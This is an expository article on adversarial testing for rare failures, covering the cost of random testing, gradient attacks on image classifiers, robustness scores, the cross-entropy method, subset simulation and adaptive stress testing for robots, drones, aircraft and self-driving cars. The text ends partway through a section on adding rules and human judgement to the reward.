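# Adversarial testing for rare failures: the limits of dense signals and expert knowledge, and the use of learned failure predictors

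## Why rare failures are hard to find by testing

Adversarial testing is the practice of choosing test situations to make a system fail. It matters most in fields where a single failure can kill people, such as autonomous driving and aviation, and AI developers have adopted it for much the same reason. The alternative is random testing (also called vanilla Monte Carlo), in which the tester draws situations as they would come up in ordinary use, runs the system on each and counts the failures. Random testing is quick and hard to improve on for a system that fails one time in twenty, but nearly every run passes when the system fails only one time in a hundred thousand.

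To find rare failures more efficiently, a tester has to know something about where they are likely to be. Most methods get that knowledge from a score that shows how close each test came to failing, or from people who know the system's weaknesses. In 2018, a group at DeepMind proposed getting it from a model trained on the failures of weaker versions of the same system.

### A robot that sometimes falls

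Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, studied a simulated humanoid robot whose only task is to stay on its feet. The neural network that controls the robot learned by trial and error over roughly 275,000 episodes (attempts of at most 1,000 time steps each), with a reward proportional to the height of the robot's head. If the head drops below 0.7 metres, the episode ends and counts as a catastrophic failure. The group tested five controllers, and the median one fell about once in 110,000 episodes.

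The trained controller is the *system under test*. Each test starts from an *initial condition* $x$ that the tester chooses, here a standing pose. A random quantity $Z$, which the tester neither sees nor controls, represents everything else in the robot or its surroundings that can affect the result. The *binary outcome* $c(x, Z)$ is 1 if the robot falls and 0 otherwise.

The *test distribution* $P_X$ is the probability of each initial condition in the use that the test represents. Uesato and colleagues built theirs by running a separately trained robot for 100,000 episodes. They discarded the first ten seconds of each episode and every episode that ended in a fall, then drew starting poses from the roughly 60 million that remained, so no fall can be blamed on an impossible starting pose. The tester may pick only poses that the distribution can produce. Earlier work on adversarial attacks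 against trained agents often did not impose this restriction.

The failure rate is the average outcome over the test distribution and the hidden randomness, $p = \mathbb{E}[c(X, Z)]$. Very different situations can have the same failure rate. If a robot has a 1 in 110,000 chance of falling from every pose, choosing poses cleverly does not help. If instead one pose in 11,000 is bad, and the robot falls from bad poses one time in ten and never from any other, the failure rate is still 1 in 110,000, but a tester who knew the bad poses would see a fall after ten tests on average. Adversarial testing helps only to the extent that failures cluster like this. Even then, passing one test does not show that a pose is safe, since the robot stays up nine times in ten from a bad pose.

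Testers have two tasks. *Failure search* means finding at least one failure with as few tests as possible, and success is usually measured by the expected number of tests until the first failure. *Risk estimation* means estimating the failure probability $p$. Uesato and colleagues require the estimate to be within a chosen factor $\rho$ of the true value, between $p/\rho$ and $p\rho$, with high probability. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) calls these tasks "falsification" and "failure probability estimation". One useful failure may be enough for a developer debugging the robot, but deciding whether to release it requires knowing the failure rate.

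### What random testing costs

Suppose the tester draws $N$ initial conditions independently from the test distribution. Each test passes with probability $1-p$, so all of them pass with probability $(1-p)^N$, which for small $p$ is very nearly $e^{-pN}$. A 95% chance of seeing at least one failure requires $e^{-pN} \le 0.05$. The natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3, so this comes to

$$N \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

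For the humanoid, that is about 330,000 tests, more than the robot needed for its entire training. A tester who stops at 10,000 has a 91% chance of seeing no failures. By the same calculation, a tester who sees no failures in $N$ tests can claim with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below $3/N$, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

Measuring the failure rate takes many more tests. The natural estimate of $p$ is the number of failures divided by $N$. Its standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$, or about $1/\sqrt{pN}$ as a fraction of $p$, so the relative precision depends almost entirely on the expected number of failures, $pN$. A relative standard error of 10% requires about 100 failures, so $N \approx 100/p$.

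| What the tester wants | Tests needed | Humanoid (1 fall in 110,000 episodes) | Self-driving car (1 failure in 100 million miles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One failure on average | $1/p$ | 110,000 episodes | 100 million miles |
| 95% chance of at least one failure | $3/p$ | 330,000 episodes | 300 million miles |
| Failure rate to a 10% relative standard error | $100/p$ | 11 million episodes | 10 billion miles |

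Uesato and colleagues report that random testing takes 77 hours, on average, to produce one fall of the humanoid. At that pace, 330,000 episodes take nearly ten days, and 11 million take most of a year. They ran a test on this scale once, because they needed a reference value of $p$ to check their methods against. It took 20 million humanoid episodes to reduce two standard errors to at most 20% of the rate.

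(Their appendix contains a slip on this point. They write there that even after $2/p$ tests the chance of having seen no failure is above 50%. The formula in the sentence before gives $e^{-2}$, which is 13.5%; a 50% chance corresponds to about $0.7/p$ tests. The argument survives the correction, since 13.5% is still a poor chance to take with a dangerous system after 220,000 humanoid tests.)

The car in the table is an example from the same paper, in which a company decides that one at-fault accident outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. By that standard, a car that causes more than one accident per 100 million miles should not be deployed. To show that its car meets the standard, the company would have to drive it at least 100 million miles, or 300 million for 95% confidence.

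Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, did this calculation with the death rate on American roads, 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that autonomous cars do no worse, a developer would need 275 million miles without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars that drove day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years. To estimate the rate to within 20%, again with 95% confidence, the developer would have to observe 96 deaths, which means 8.8 billion miles and about 400 years. (A 20% margin at 95% confidence is roughly two standard errors of 10% each, which is why 96 comes out so close to the 100 above.)

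Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015, when Kalra and Paddock made their comparison. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, now reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, close to the smaller RAND figure of 275 million. That figure assumes no deaths and a constant failure rate, whereas a commercial fleet's software changes over time, so Waymo's miles are not quite the demonstration Kalra and Paddock had in mind. A French trade-press report, Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, notes that Waymo still lacks the miles to isolate fatal crashes in its statistics. Waymo also gathered its miles by running a service, whereas a test meant to decide whether to launch a service has to be done before the launch.

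Machine-learning researchers usually manage with a few thousand test cases, mostly because they measure averages. If the loss on each test lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that 15,000 random tests are enough for 95% confidence that the true average loss is at most 0.01 above the measured one. An error of 0.01 is small for most purposes, but it is about 1,100 times the humanoid's failure rate.

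The guarantee weakens further if the loss from one failure is far larger than the value of an ordinary success, because the number of tests in Hoeffding's bound grows with the square of the largest possible loss. For the self-driving car, Uesato and colleagues calculate that $10^{16}$ times as many trips are needed as with a bounded loss. That number is too pessimistic, since the bound doesn't account for how rarely the large loss occurs. If the probability of a crash is roughly the inverse of its loss, a calculation from the variance gives a factor nearer $10^8$, which is still very large.

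### How little a pass or a fall teaches

All of this assumes that the tester picks situations at random. A tester could instead try to use each result to decide where to look next, but a binary outcome gives very little information to guide that choice.

Information theory puts a number on this. The entropy of a binary outcome, the average amount of information that it carries, is

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

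bits. A fair coin flip carries one bit. At a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, close to the humanoid's, one random test carries about 0.00018 bits, so that 100,000 tests carry about as much as 18 coin flips. Most of that arrives with the one test in 100,000 that fails. A pass, which the tester expected anyway, is worth some 0.000014 bits.

The low figure comes from the choice of tests as much as from the robot. If the tester could pick poses from which the robot falls half the time, each test would provide a full bit of information. But picking such poses requires already knowing roughly where the failures are, and passed tests help little with that. A test returns 0 whether the robot stands steady or staggers, drops almost to the threshold and just recovers. A search method therefore can't use these results to move from safer poses towards more dangerous ones.

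Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, describe the same difficulty in training. Most of the available data contains almost no information about rare events, so the amount of data needed often grows dramatically as the events become rarer. They divide driving data into normal events, whose contributions to the learning signal average out to zero, and critical events, which carry the signal. They prove that training only on the critical events multiplies the variance of the signal by at most the fraction of events that are critical. If one event in a million is critical, the variance falls at least a millionfold.

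This theorem assumes, as Liu and Feng state, that individual contributions are typically as large in normal events as in critical ones. They find that plausible early in training, when a network's responses are still close to random. The assumption does not hold for a count of falls, because a normal test contributes exactly zero. Such tests add no noise, so discarding them afterwards gains nothing. The tester saves effort only by recognising them in advance and not running them.

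Liu and Feng warn that the critical set should include near misses as well as crashes, because a narrowly avoided crash is also informative. If a test records only pass or fail, a near miss counts as an ordinary pass.

### Dense signals, expert knowledge and the claim of 2018

A *dense signal* is a number or gradient, available on nearly every test, that shows how close the system came to failing. For the humanoid, this could be the head's lowest height during an episode. A dip to 0.75 metres is a near miss, and a tester can look for poses that bring the head lower.

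*Expert knowledge* is what people know about where and how a system is likely to fail. An engineer who has watched the robot for a week might suspect that it falls when it starts with its weight on one leg, and test those poses first.

Uesato and colleagues write in their introduction that adversarial testing is a well-established idea but "typically requires either a dense optimization signal or expert domain knowledge". They present their failure predictor, which is trained on weaker versions of the robot, as a way to avoid both requirements.

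The sentence is a generalisation about earlier methods, and the paper supports it with a literature review rather than a proof. The cross-entropy method, for example, needs a continuous score because it repeatedly shifts its choice of tests towards those that scored worst. The paper estimates that with only the humanoid's binary outcomes, this method would need significantly more than 300,000 episodes to arrive at a useful choice of tests. The paper also cites a robotics method that estimates collision probabilities but needs an analytic model of the environment, and several methods that test parts of self-driving systems against requirements for those parts, such as keeping a safe distance.

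Corso and colleagues largely agree in their later survey. They call random search inefficient or even intractable when failures are rare, and recommend guiding the search with a cost function that measures how safe each run was. They also note that the design of such a function depends on the application and may be ad hoc, so a dense signal often includes some expert knowledge.

However, a baseline in the 2018 paper uses neither a score nor an expert. It reruns the initial conditions from which the robot fell during training, starting with the most recent.

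A dense signal can also be missing because of how the testing problem is set up, even when the system could provide one. Uesato and colleagues give the tester only the binary outcome, although the simulator computes the humanoid's head height at every step and the robot's own reward depended on it. This setup is a fair model of a system for which nobody has a trustworthy score, but for this robot, head height was an obvious candidate to try.

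If a tester knows only whether each past test passed or failed, and has no reason to think one untried situation is more likely to cause a failure than another, no method of choosing among the untried situations can be expected to beat choosing at random. To do better, the tester needs information from another source.

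## Searching with a score that shows how close a system came to failing

The kind of dense signal a tester can build depends on their access to the system. With access to a neural network's internals, the tester can calculate which small change to an input pushes the output furthest towards an error. With only a simulator, the tester has to run the system, measure how close each run came to failing, and use those measurements to choose the next runs.

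### Following the gradient of an image classifier

The loss $J(\theta, x, y)$ of an image classifier measures how badly the network with weights $\theta$ does on an image $x$ whose correct label is $y$. Training software computes how the loss depends on each weight in a single backward pass through the network, called backpropagation. The same procedure can compute the gradient $\nabla_x J$, which describes how the loss depends on each pixel. The gradient has one number per pixel, and the sign of that number shows whether brightening the pixel raises or lowers the loss.

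Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, built a one-step attack from these signs. Every pixel moves by the same small amount $\epsilon$, in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

A linear example shows why a small step can be enough. Suppose a classifier's score is a weighted sum of 1,000 inputs, and each weight is either 0.01 or -0.01. Moving one input by 0.02 changes the score by only 0.0002. The signed step moves every input by 0.02 in the direction that lowers the score, so the score falls by 0.2. If the classifier's threshold is zero, an image that scored 0.15 now gets the wrong label.

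If the tester moved each input up or down by 0.02 at random, most of the effects on the score would cancel. The score would typically move by about 0.006, which is 0.0002 times the square root of 1,000. Using the gradient therefore moves the score about 32 times as far in this example, and that ratio grows with the square root of the number of inputs.

Goodfellow and colleagues tried the attack on images of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1. They used a step of 0.25, which leaves the digits readable to people. A one-layer classifier misclassified 99.9% of the altered images. A deeper network misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

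The attack works, but a direct test did not support the explanation for it. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly around each input. If so, an image and its altered copy should lie in the same linear region of the network. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they lay in different regions, and that the network was less linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions. A tester therefore has some reason to take several smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each.

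The altered images are also unlikely to occur naturally, as Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledge. They matter a great deal if someone might attack the system, but they contribute little to an estimate of the failure rate under the test distribution.

### Measuring a near miss in a simulator

A tester who can't see inside the system can still record what happens in each simulated run. For vehicles, the usual score is the *miss distance*, the smallest distance between the vehicle and anything it might hit. A related score, the time to collision, is how long two vehicles would take to collide if they kept their current speeds. It distinguishes a car that is approaching fast from one that is standing safely a metre away.

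Many safety requirements involve more than one distance. Engineers can write such requirements as formulas in *temporal logic*, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "eventually", and then compute a number for each run, called the formula's *robustness*. The number is positive if the run satisfied the requirement, negative if it did not, and close to zero if the run narrowly satisfied or narrowly violated it.

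The conversion turns a condition such as "distance at least 500" into a margin, the distance minus 500. "And" takes the smaller of two margins, and "or" takes the larger. "Always" takes the smallest value over the whole run, and "eventually" takes the largest.

Corso and colleagues give an example from aviation. Two aircraft must never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and, at the same moment, less than 100 feet apart vertically. Put the other way round, at every moment either the horizontal distance $d_h$ must be at least 500 feet or the vertical distance $d_v$ must be at least 100. The robustness is therefore

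$$\rho = \min_t \, \max\big(d_h(t) - 500,\; d_v(t) - 100\big).$$

Here is an invented encounter, with all distances in feet:

| Time | $d_h$ | $d_v$ | $d_h - 500$ | $d_v - 100$ | Larger margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 3,000 | 300 | 2,500 | 200 | 2,500 |
| 10 s | 1,200 | 220 | 700 | 120 | 700 |
| 20 s | 400 | 140 | −100 | 40 | 40 |
| 30 s | 900 | 180 | 400 | 80 | 400 |

The smallest value in the last column is 40, so the aircraft satisfied the rule with 40 feet to spare. If the vertical separation at 20 seconds had been 50 feet smaller, the score would have been −10 and the run would have been a failure.

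A tester who needs to find only one failure can use the score with almost any general-purpose optimiser that works without gradients. Simulated annealing, for example, makes a random change to the situation, keeps it if the score shows that the system came closer to failure, and sometimes keeps it even if the system moved further from it. This helps the search escape from near misses that no small change can turn into a failure. Estimating risk requires more care, because the tester has to keep track of how likely each situation was. The cross-entropy method and subset simulation both do this.

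### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method starts with the test distribution and shifts it towards danger in rounds. A round goes as follows:

1. Draw, say, 1,000 situations from the current distribution and run the system on each.
2. Sort the runs by score and set a temporary failure threshold that the worst 10% of them cross. If this threshold would be stricter than the real one, use the real one.
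3. Weight each run that crossed the threshold by the probability of its situation under the test distribution, divided by its probability under the current distribution.
4. Fit a new distribution to the weighted runs and use it in the next round.

The weights steer the search towards situations that are likely as well as dangerous. Without them, the distribution could drift towards conditions that would almost never arise in use.

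Suppose a drone crashes whenever a gust is more than 4.75 standard deviations stronger than average. If gust strength follows a normal distribution, this happens about once in a million flights. The simulator returns the drone's smallest clearance from the ground, which shrinks steadily as the gust gets stronger. In each round, the tester fits a normal distribution by adjusting only its centre.

In the first round, the worst 10% of flights have gusts above 1.28, and the average gust among them is 1.76, so the next distribution is centred there. The second round moves the centre to 3.32 and the third to 4.80. Ignoring sampling noise, the failure rate among test flights has risen from one in a million to about one in two after 3,000 runs. To estimate the original rate, the tester keeps drawing from the final distribution and counts each crash at its weight. A crash at a gust of 4.75 counts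 as about 1/80,000 of a failure.

This example favours the method because it has only one variable and the fitted distribution suits it well. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018), O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues applied the method to a complete driving system on a simulated motorway. They searched over the other cars' starting positions and speeds, and over their drivers' behaviour, which they had modelled on recordings of real American traffic. They scored each run by its shortest time to collision. The method produced between 2 and 20 times as many dangerous events as random testing, which is a useful gain but far smaller than the gain for the drone.

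The temporary thresholds matter most in the early rounds, when no run comes close to a real failure. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models* (2017) sets them by hand in a lane-change test. In a real crash, the gap between two vehicles reaches zero, but the test counts a run as a "crash" if the gap or the time to collision falls to some value above zero. Changing those two values produces a sequence of events that are less rare than a real crash, with 1,000 runs for each round.

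### Subset simulation

Fitting a distribution is hard when a situation has hundreds of variables. Subset simulation instead keeps a population of runs and moves it towards failure in stages. Siu-Kui Au and James Beck developed it to estimate how likely tall buildings and bridges are to fail in earthquakes.

Zuev (2015), in *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation*, introduces the idea with coins. Twenty heads in a row have a probability of about one in a million, but each further head, given the ones before it, has a probability of one half. A rare event can be the end of a chain of events that are each fairly common. In a safety test, a score supplies the links of the chain, because every failure has to pass through the near misses first. If $F_1, F_2, \dots, F_m$ are stricter and stricter thresholds and the last is the real failure, then

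$$P(F_m) = P(F_1) \, P(F_2 \mid F_1) \cdots P(F_m \mid F_{m-1}).$$

The tester begins with 1,000 runs from the test distribution, sorts them by score, and sets the first threshold between the 100th and 101st worst, so about 10% of the test distribution lies beyond it. The tester keeps the 100 worst runs and needs 900 more from beyond the threshold.

The tester makes those 900 by modifying the 100, because drawing them directly would waste nine runs in ten at this level and far more at later ones. Starting from one of the 100, the tester proposes a small random change to each variable, accepts or rejects each change according to how likely the new value is under the test distribution, and runs the system on the result. If the new run is still beyond the threshold, the new situation joins the population and becomes the next starting point. Otherwise, the tester counts the old situation again.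 Once the population is back to 1,000, the tester sorts it and sets the second threshold in the same way.

For a failure rate of one in a million, six levels suffice:

$$10^{-6} = 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1.$$

With 1,000 runs at each of the six levels, the total is 6,000, or 5,500 if the tester reuses the results of the runs kept from one level to the next. If all the runs were independent, the relative standard error would be about 9.5% for each factor and about 23% for the product of all six. Random testing needs about 18.5 million runs for the same precision.

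In practice the error is larger, because each new situation resembles the one it came from. How much larger depends heavily on the random step. *Bayesian Post-Processor and other Enhancements of Subset Simulation for Estimating Failure Probabilities* (2011) explains that the original Metropolis algorithm, which accepts or rejects a change to all the variables at once, does not work with many variables, because successive situations are then highly correlated. The usual remedy is to accept or reject the change to each variable separately. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) describes another, drawing each level's situations from a fitted distribution instead of a chain, but this again requires fitting a distribution.

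If two thresholds are too far apart, reaching the second from the first is itself a rare event, and *Approximate Bayesian Computation by Subset Simulation* (2014) warns that the original problem then returns. Putting them very close together avoids this but requires many more levels. According to *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* (2026), practitioners place the thresholds so that between 10% and 30% of the runs pass each one. A failure rate of one in a million takes six levels at 10% and twelve at 30%.

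Even 6,000 runs can be too many if a single simulation takes hours. For this case, *Bayesian subset simulation* (2016) combines subset simulation with methods for designing computer experiments that take a long time to run. It fits a fast statistical model of the score to a limited number of real runs and uses that model in place of most of the simulations. The estimate then depends on how well the model describes the region near failure, where the tester has the least data.

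### Why both methods collapse on a binary outcome

Now suppose that the simulator returns only 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, with the failure rate still at one in a million. The chance that the first 1,000 runs contain any failure at all is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{1000} \approx 0.001,$$

or 0.1%. In the other 99.9% of cases, all 1,000 results are zeros. Sorting them does nothing, and there is no worst 10% to keep.

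The cross-entropy method can only treat these tied runs alike. If it keeps all 1,000, the new distribution matches the old one, apart from sampling noise. If it keeps 100 at random, the new distribution is a noisier copy. Neither choice moves the search closer to a failure, so the next round has the same 0.1% chance as the first.

Subset simulation does not work when the score can only be 0 or 1, because a threshold on that score admits either every run or only failures, which leaves no intermediate events. The product above then has only two factors, $1 \times 10^{-6}$, and estimating the second is the tester's original problem.

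Neither method works well even if one of the 1,000 runs in the first round happens to fail. The estimated failure rate would then be one in a thousand, which is a thousand times too high. The cross-entropy method would have to fit its new distribution to that single failure, so it would go on to test minor variations of it and miss any other kind. Collecting 100 failures for a reasonable fit would take about 100 million runs, as many as random testing needs to measure the rate directly.

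Uesato and colleagues left both methods out of their experiments for essentially this reason. The humanoid's failure rate supports their decision, since 1,000 episodes have less than a 1% chance of containing a fall.

The collapse happens only when failures are rare. If a system fails in 10% of runs, the first 1,000 runs contain about 100 failures, and the cross-entropy method can work with pass/fail results alone.

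### How scores go wrong

*Non-smooth scores.* The aircraft formula switches abruptly between margins and between moments. When the aircraft are 3,000 feet apart horizontally and 300 vertically, the horizontal margin is larger, and a 100-foot change in height doesn't affect it. The gradient for height is then exactly zero, although height will determine the outcome a few seconds later. This problem shows up as a stalled search, or as gradients that point in quite different directions for two nearly identical runs.

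The usual repair is to replace the minimum with a smooth approximation that gives some weight to every value:

$$\min(a_1, \dots, a_n) \approx -\frac{1}{b} \log \sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-b a_i}.$$

A larger $b$ makes the approximation more accurate but brings back the sharp corners. Dawson and Fan, in *A Bayesian approach to breaking things*, use this formula with $b = 100$ in a game of hide-and-seek between robots. The approximation can be too low by as much as $(\log n)/b$. For the roughly 1,000 time steps in one of their runs, that is about 7 centimetres, and some of the seekers can see only 25 centimetres. A tester who smooths a score should therefore check every failure found with it against the original rule.

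*Variables on different scales.* Suppose the aircraft are 600 feet apart horizontally and 150 vertically. The margins are 100 and 50 feet, so the horizontal margin sets the score. But if the separations in the test encounters range over 10,000 feet horizontally and only 1,000 vertically, the margins are 1% and 5% of those ranges, and the vertical one is arguably the larger safety margin. A tester can check for this problem by recording which variable set the score in each run. If it is nearly always the same one, the others are probably not guiding the search.

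Dividing each margin by the range of its variable puts the margins on a common scale. Corso and colleagues point out that the tester may not know these ranges in advance and would then need some preliminary runs to find them. They also describe an alternative that scores each variable separately and uses a bandit algorithm (a rule that shifts effort towards whichever option has worked best so far) to choose which score to pursue next. The algorithm has to use some tests on unpromising variables before it can identify them.

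*Gradients without a useful direction.* Some scores are flat wherever the system is safe. In Dawson and Fan's power-grid simulation, the penalty for breaking a voltage limit is zero until the voltage passes the limit, so before then its gradient can't show which changes bring the voltage closer to the limit. Measuring the distance to the nearest limit would fix this particular score. Collisions and other sudden contacts cause a different problem, because they make the score jump and the gradient just before the jump doesn't reflect it.

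A tester can check whether the gradient helps by comparing gradient steps with random steps of the same size. If the gradient steps do no better on average, the tester can start the search from many different points, add random noise to each step, or replace gradients with a method such as subset simulation. All of these require more runs, particularly when a situation has many variables. The tester can also use them when repeated searches all end in the same near miss.

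A tester who can only submit inputs and read outputs can't run backpropagation. They can estimate the gradient by changing one input at a time if the system returns a numerical output, such as the token probabilities that some language-model developers provide. For the 1,000-input classifier, this takes 1,001 runs, whereas a tester with full access needs one backward pass.

Another option is to attack a substitute network and hope that the same inputs also fool the real one. Goodfellow and colleagues found that this often works, but less well than attacking the real network directly. Their digit classifier got 89.4% of the images wrong when the attack used the classifier's own gradients, and 40.9% when it used those of a second network trained to resist such attacks.

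*Scores that improve without approaching a failure.* This defect is the hardest to notice because the search appears to be going well. A humanoid robot might crouch to keep its balance, which lowers its head and moves a head-height score closer to the failure threshold while making a fall less likely. Two cars in neighbouring lanes can routinely pass within a metre of each other without danger. A search on head height or miss distance could return many such cases. The warning sign is a score that gets steadily closer to the threshold over many rounds while the search finds no real failures.

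The opposite error, where a failure happens without any near miss in the score, does more damage to risk estimation. At the first level, subset simulation may discard the situations that lead to such failures, along with the rest of the 90% it drops. The risk estimate is then too low, and later rounds don't reveal this. Running a batch of random tests alongside the search helps, but only with failures common enough to appear in that batch.

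The real fix is a better score, and designing one takes knowledge of the system. For instance, time to collision doesn't count harmless cars in the next lane as near failures. Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition*, went further and replaced distance with the probability of a collision. They gave collisions a value of 1 and safe endings a value of 0. Working backwards, they set the value of every other traffic state to the average value of the states that could follow it, weighted by how likely each was. A state then has a value above 0 only if it can lead to a collision.

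In simulated left turns, this approach found more failures than either random testing or the cross-entropy method. But it requires full access to the simulator's state and a value for every combination of states. Each vehicle had 900 possible states, which makes 810,000 combinations for two vehicles and about 600 trillion for five. For the five-vehicle scene, the researchers had to analyse the tested car with one other car at a time and train a neural network to combine the results.

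Subset simulation assumes that the same situation always gets the same score. If a robot can either stumble or stay steady from the same starting pose, some of the situations in the worst 10% are there only by chance. The tester can repeat each run and average the scores, which multiplies the number of runs, or treat the simulator's random seed as one more variable to search over. The second option is impossible on a physical robot because the tester can't control the randomness.

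### A differentiable simulator for drones and power grids

The signed-gradient attack needs derivatives of a neural network. In a 2023 robotics conference paper, Dawson and Fan extend the idea to whole physical systems. They write the simulator so that software can differentiate it automatically, and they can then use the gradient to calculate how a small change in the wind, for example, would affect a swarm of drones.

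The drones have to reach a goal while staying in radio contact. The score uses the second eigenvalue of the network's Laplacian matrix, which falls to zero when the swarm splits into groups that cannot communicate. The penalty grows as the eigenvalue shrinks, so a swarm that is about to split scores worse than a tightly connected one. A situation consists of 1,280 numbers that describe the wind and the strength of the radio links. In the power-grid problem, the situation is the condition of each transmission line, and a failure is a breach of the grid's voltage or power limits.

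If $J(y)$ is the score of situation $y$, with higher values for worse outcomes, and $p(y)$ is its probability under the test distribution, the method draws situations in proportion to

$$p(y)\, e^{J(y)}.$$

It therefore favours situations that are both likely and damaging. Each step moves $y$ slightly along the gradient of the logarithm of this expression, adds random noise, and accepts or rejects the result by a rule that keeps the samples in proportion to the expression. The noise lets the search leave one kind of failure and find another. Between rounds, the method adjusts the system's design to handle the failures found so far, then looks for new ones.

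Dawson and Fan tested the repaired designs on 100,000 random situations. For the drones and the power grid, the designs repaired with ordinary gradient descent handled every failure that method had predicted, but the random tests revealed a long tail of others. Training the design on random situations failed in the same way. The sampling method predicted the worst cases accurately, even without gradients, so its success in finding varied failures came from the sampling.

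The gradients helped in other ways. Dawson and Fan report solutions with up to 10 times lower cost, and up to 2 times fewer iterations, than with gradient-free techniques. "Cost" here is the score of the repaired design, so the factor of 10 measures the quality of the repair and not the number of failures found. Calculating gradients also made the program take 2 to 3 times as long to run. On these figures, the saving in iterations roughly pays for the gradients, and the better designs are the actual gain. (The paper is unclear about the drones. The same sentence describes the two versions as similar on the formation problem and then lists formation control among the problems where gradients converge much faster.)

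None of these failures was especially rare. Each power line had a 5% chance of being out, so about 64% of random situations in the smaller, 20-line network included at least one outage. Dawson and Fan leave combining their approach with rare-event methods to future work. They also note that their approach can find only the failures that the simulator models. In another of their experiments, a robot arm pushes a bottle aside. The simulator treats the bottle as a cylinder on a perfectly flat table, so it would never show the bottle catching on a rough patch and tipping over.

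## Guiding the search with expert knowledge

Someone chose to model the table in the bottle simulator as flat, and every test depends on choices like this. People decide what may vary between runs, how likely each variation is, and what counts as a failure. They need to know the system to decide well. They can also write scenarios by hand, add rules such as traffic laws, design a reward to guide the search, list the kinds of failure to look for, or try to break the system themselves.

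### Choosing what may vary

*Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2020) tests a simulated car that approaches a crossing while a pedestrian tries to cross. At each time step, the tester controls six numbers: the pedestrian's acceleration along and across the road, and the errors in the car's readings of the pedestrian's position and velocity in the same two directions. Inputs like these, which the environment imposes on a system during a run, are called *disturbances*. They give the tester more control than in the humanoid test, where the tester chose only the starting pose.

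A search that sets only six numbers per step has a realistic chance of finding a dangerous combination, but it can't discover that the car brakes too late on wet roads if none of the six controls how wet the road is.

The tester also has to specify a model of how likely each disturbance is, which can come from experts or from data, according to the 2020 survey by Corso and colleagues. A mistake in this model can hide a failure completely. Lipkis and Agogino, in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, a 2023 paper from NASA, warn that even leaving out a small correlation between time steps can do this.

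Suppose an aircraft misses the runway only if a strong wind blows from the same side for ten seconds. If the model gives each second an independent 16% chance of such a wind, the probability of ten such seconds in a row is about one in 100 million. But if real gusts last ten seconds at a time, the probability is 16%.

Writing scenarios by hand narrows the search further. For example, the humanoid falls once in 110,000 episodes, and an engineer might suspect a group of poses that makes up 1% of the test distribution. Testing only those poses takes 1,100 episodes per fall if every fall starts from one of them, but never finds a fall if none does. Each scenario also takes time to write, and the tester can't calculate a failure rate from a set of scenarios without knowing how often each one comes up in use.

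### Adaptive stress testing

In adaptive stress testing, a reinforcement learner, a program that learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, writes the scenarios. The aim is to find the most likely failure. The survey by Corso and colleagues lists this task alongside failure search and risk estimation. Researchers first used the method on aircraft collision-avoidance systems and later on cars.

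The learner takes the place of the environment. At each time step it picks a disturbance, such as a sudden step by the pedestrian, and the simulator works out how the car responds. The learner then receives a reward. In the crossing tests, the reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the car has failed} \\ -\alpha - \beta d & \text{if time runs out without a failure} \\ -M(a) & \text{at any other step.} \end{cases}$$

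Here $d$ is the distance between the car and the pedestrian at the end of the run. $M(a)$ is the Mahalanobis distance of the disturbance $a$, roughly the number of standard deviations between it and an average disturbance. The constant $\alpha$ is large, so even an unlikely failure scores better than a likely pass.

The penalty $M(a)$ discourages unlikely failures. If the disturbances are independent, the log-probability of a sequence is the sum of the log-probabilities of its disturbances. Rewarding a learner at each step with the log-probability of its disturbance would therefore direct its search toward the most likely sequence that ends in failure. The Mahalanobis distance is a convenient but inexact substitute for this reward. Over three time steps, it penalizes one disturbance of three standard deviations as much as three disturbances of one standard deviation each, although under a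 normal distribution the three small ones are about 20 times as likely.

*Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) sets $\alpha$ to 10,000 and $\beta$ to 1,000. A run that ends with the pedestrian 5 metres from the car therefore receives a penalty of 15,000, and one that ends with the pedestrian 1 metre away receives a penalty of 11,000. The learner can use this difference to rank two passes by how close they came to a collision.

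The distance term is a dense signal built from expert knowledge, because an engineer has to decide whether distance is a sensible measure of danger, when to measure it and how heavily to weight it.

The choice of learner also affects how well the search works. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) compares deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network picks the disturbances, with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of disturbance sequences and uses more runs on the branches that have scored well. Deep reinforcement learning found failures that were more likely to occur, and found them more efficiently.

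### Adding rules and human judgement to the reward

The most likely failures are not always useful. Corso, Du and colleagues ran adaptive stress testing on a scene with two cars and two pedestrians and asked for 25 failures. In all 25, the leading car stopped well before the crossing and then a pedestrian walked up to the car, so better driving software could not have prevented any of them.

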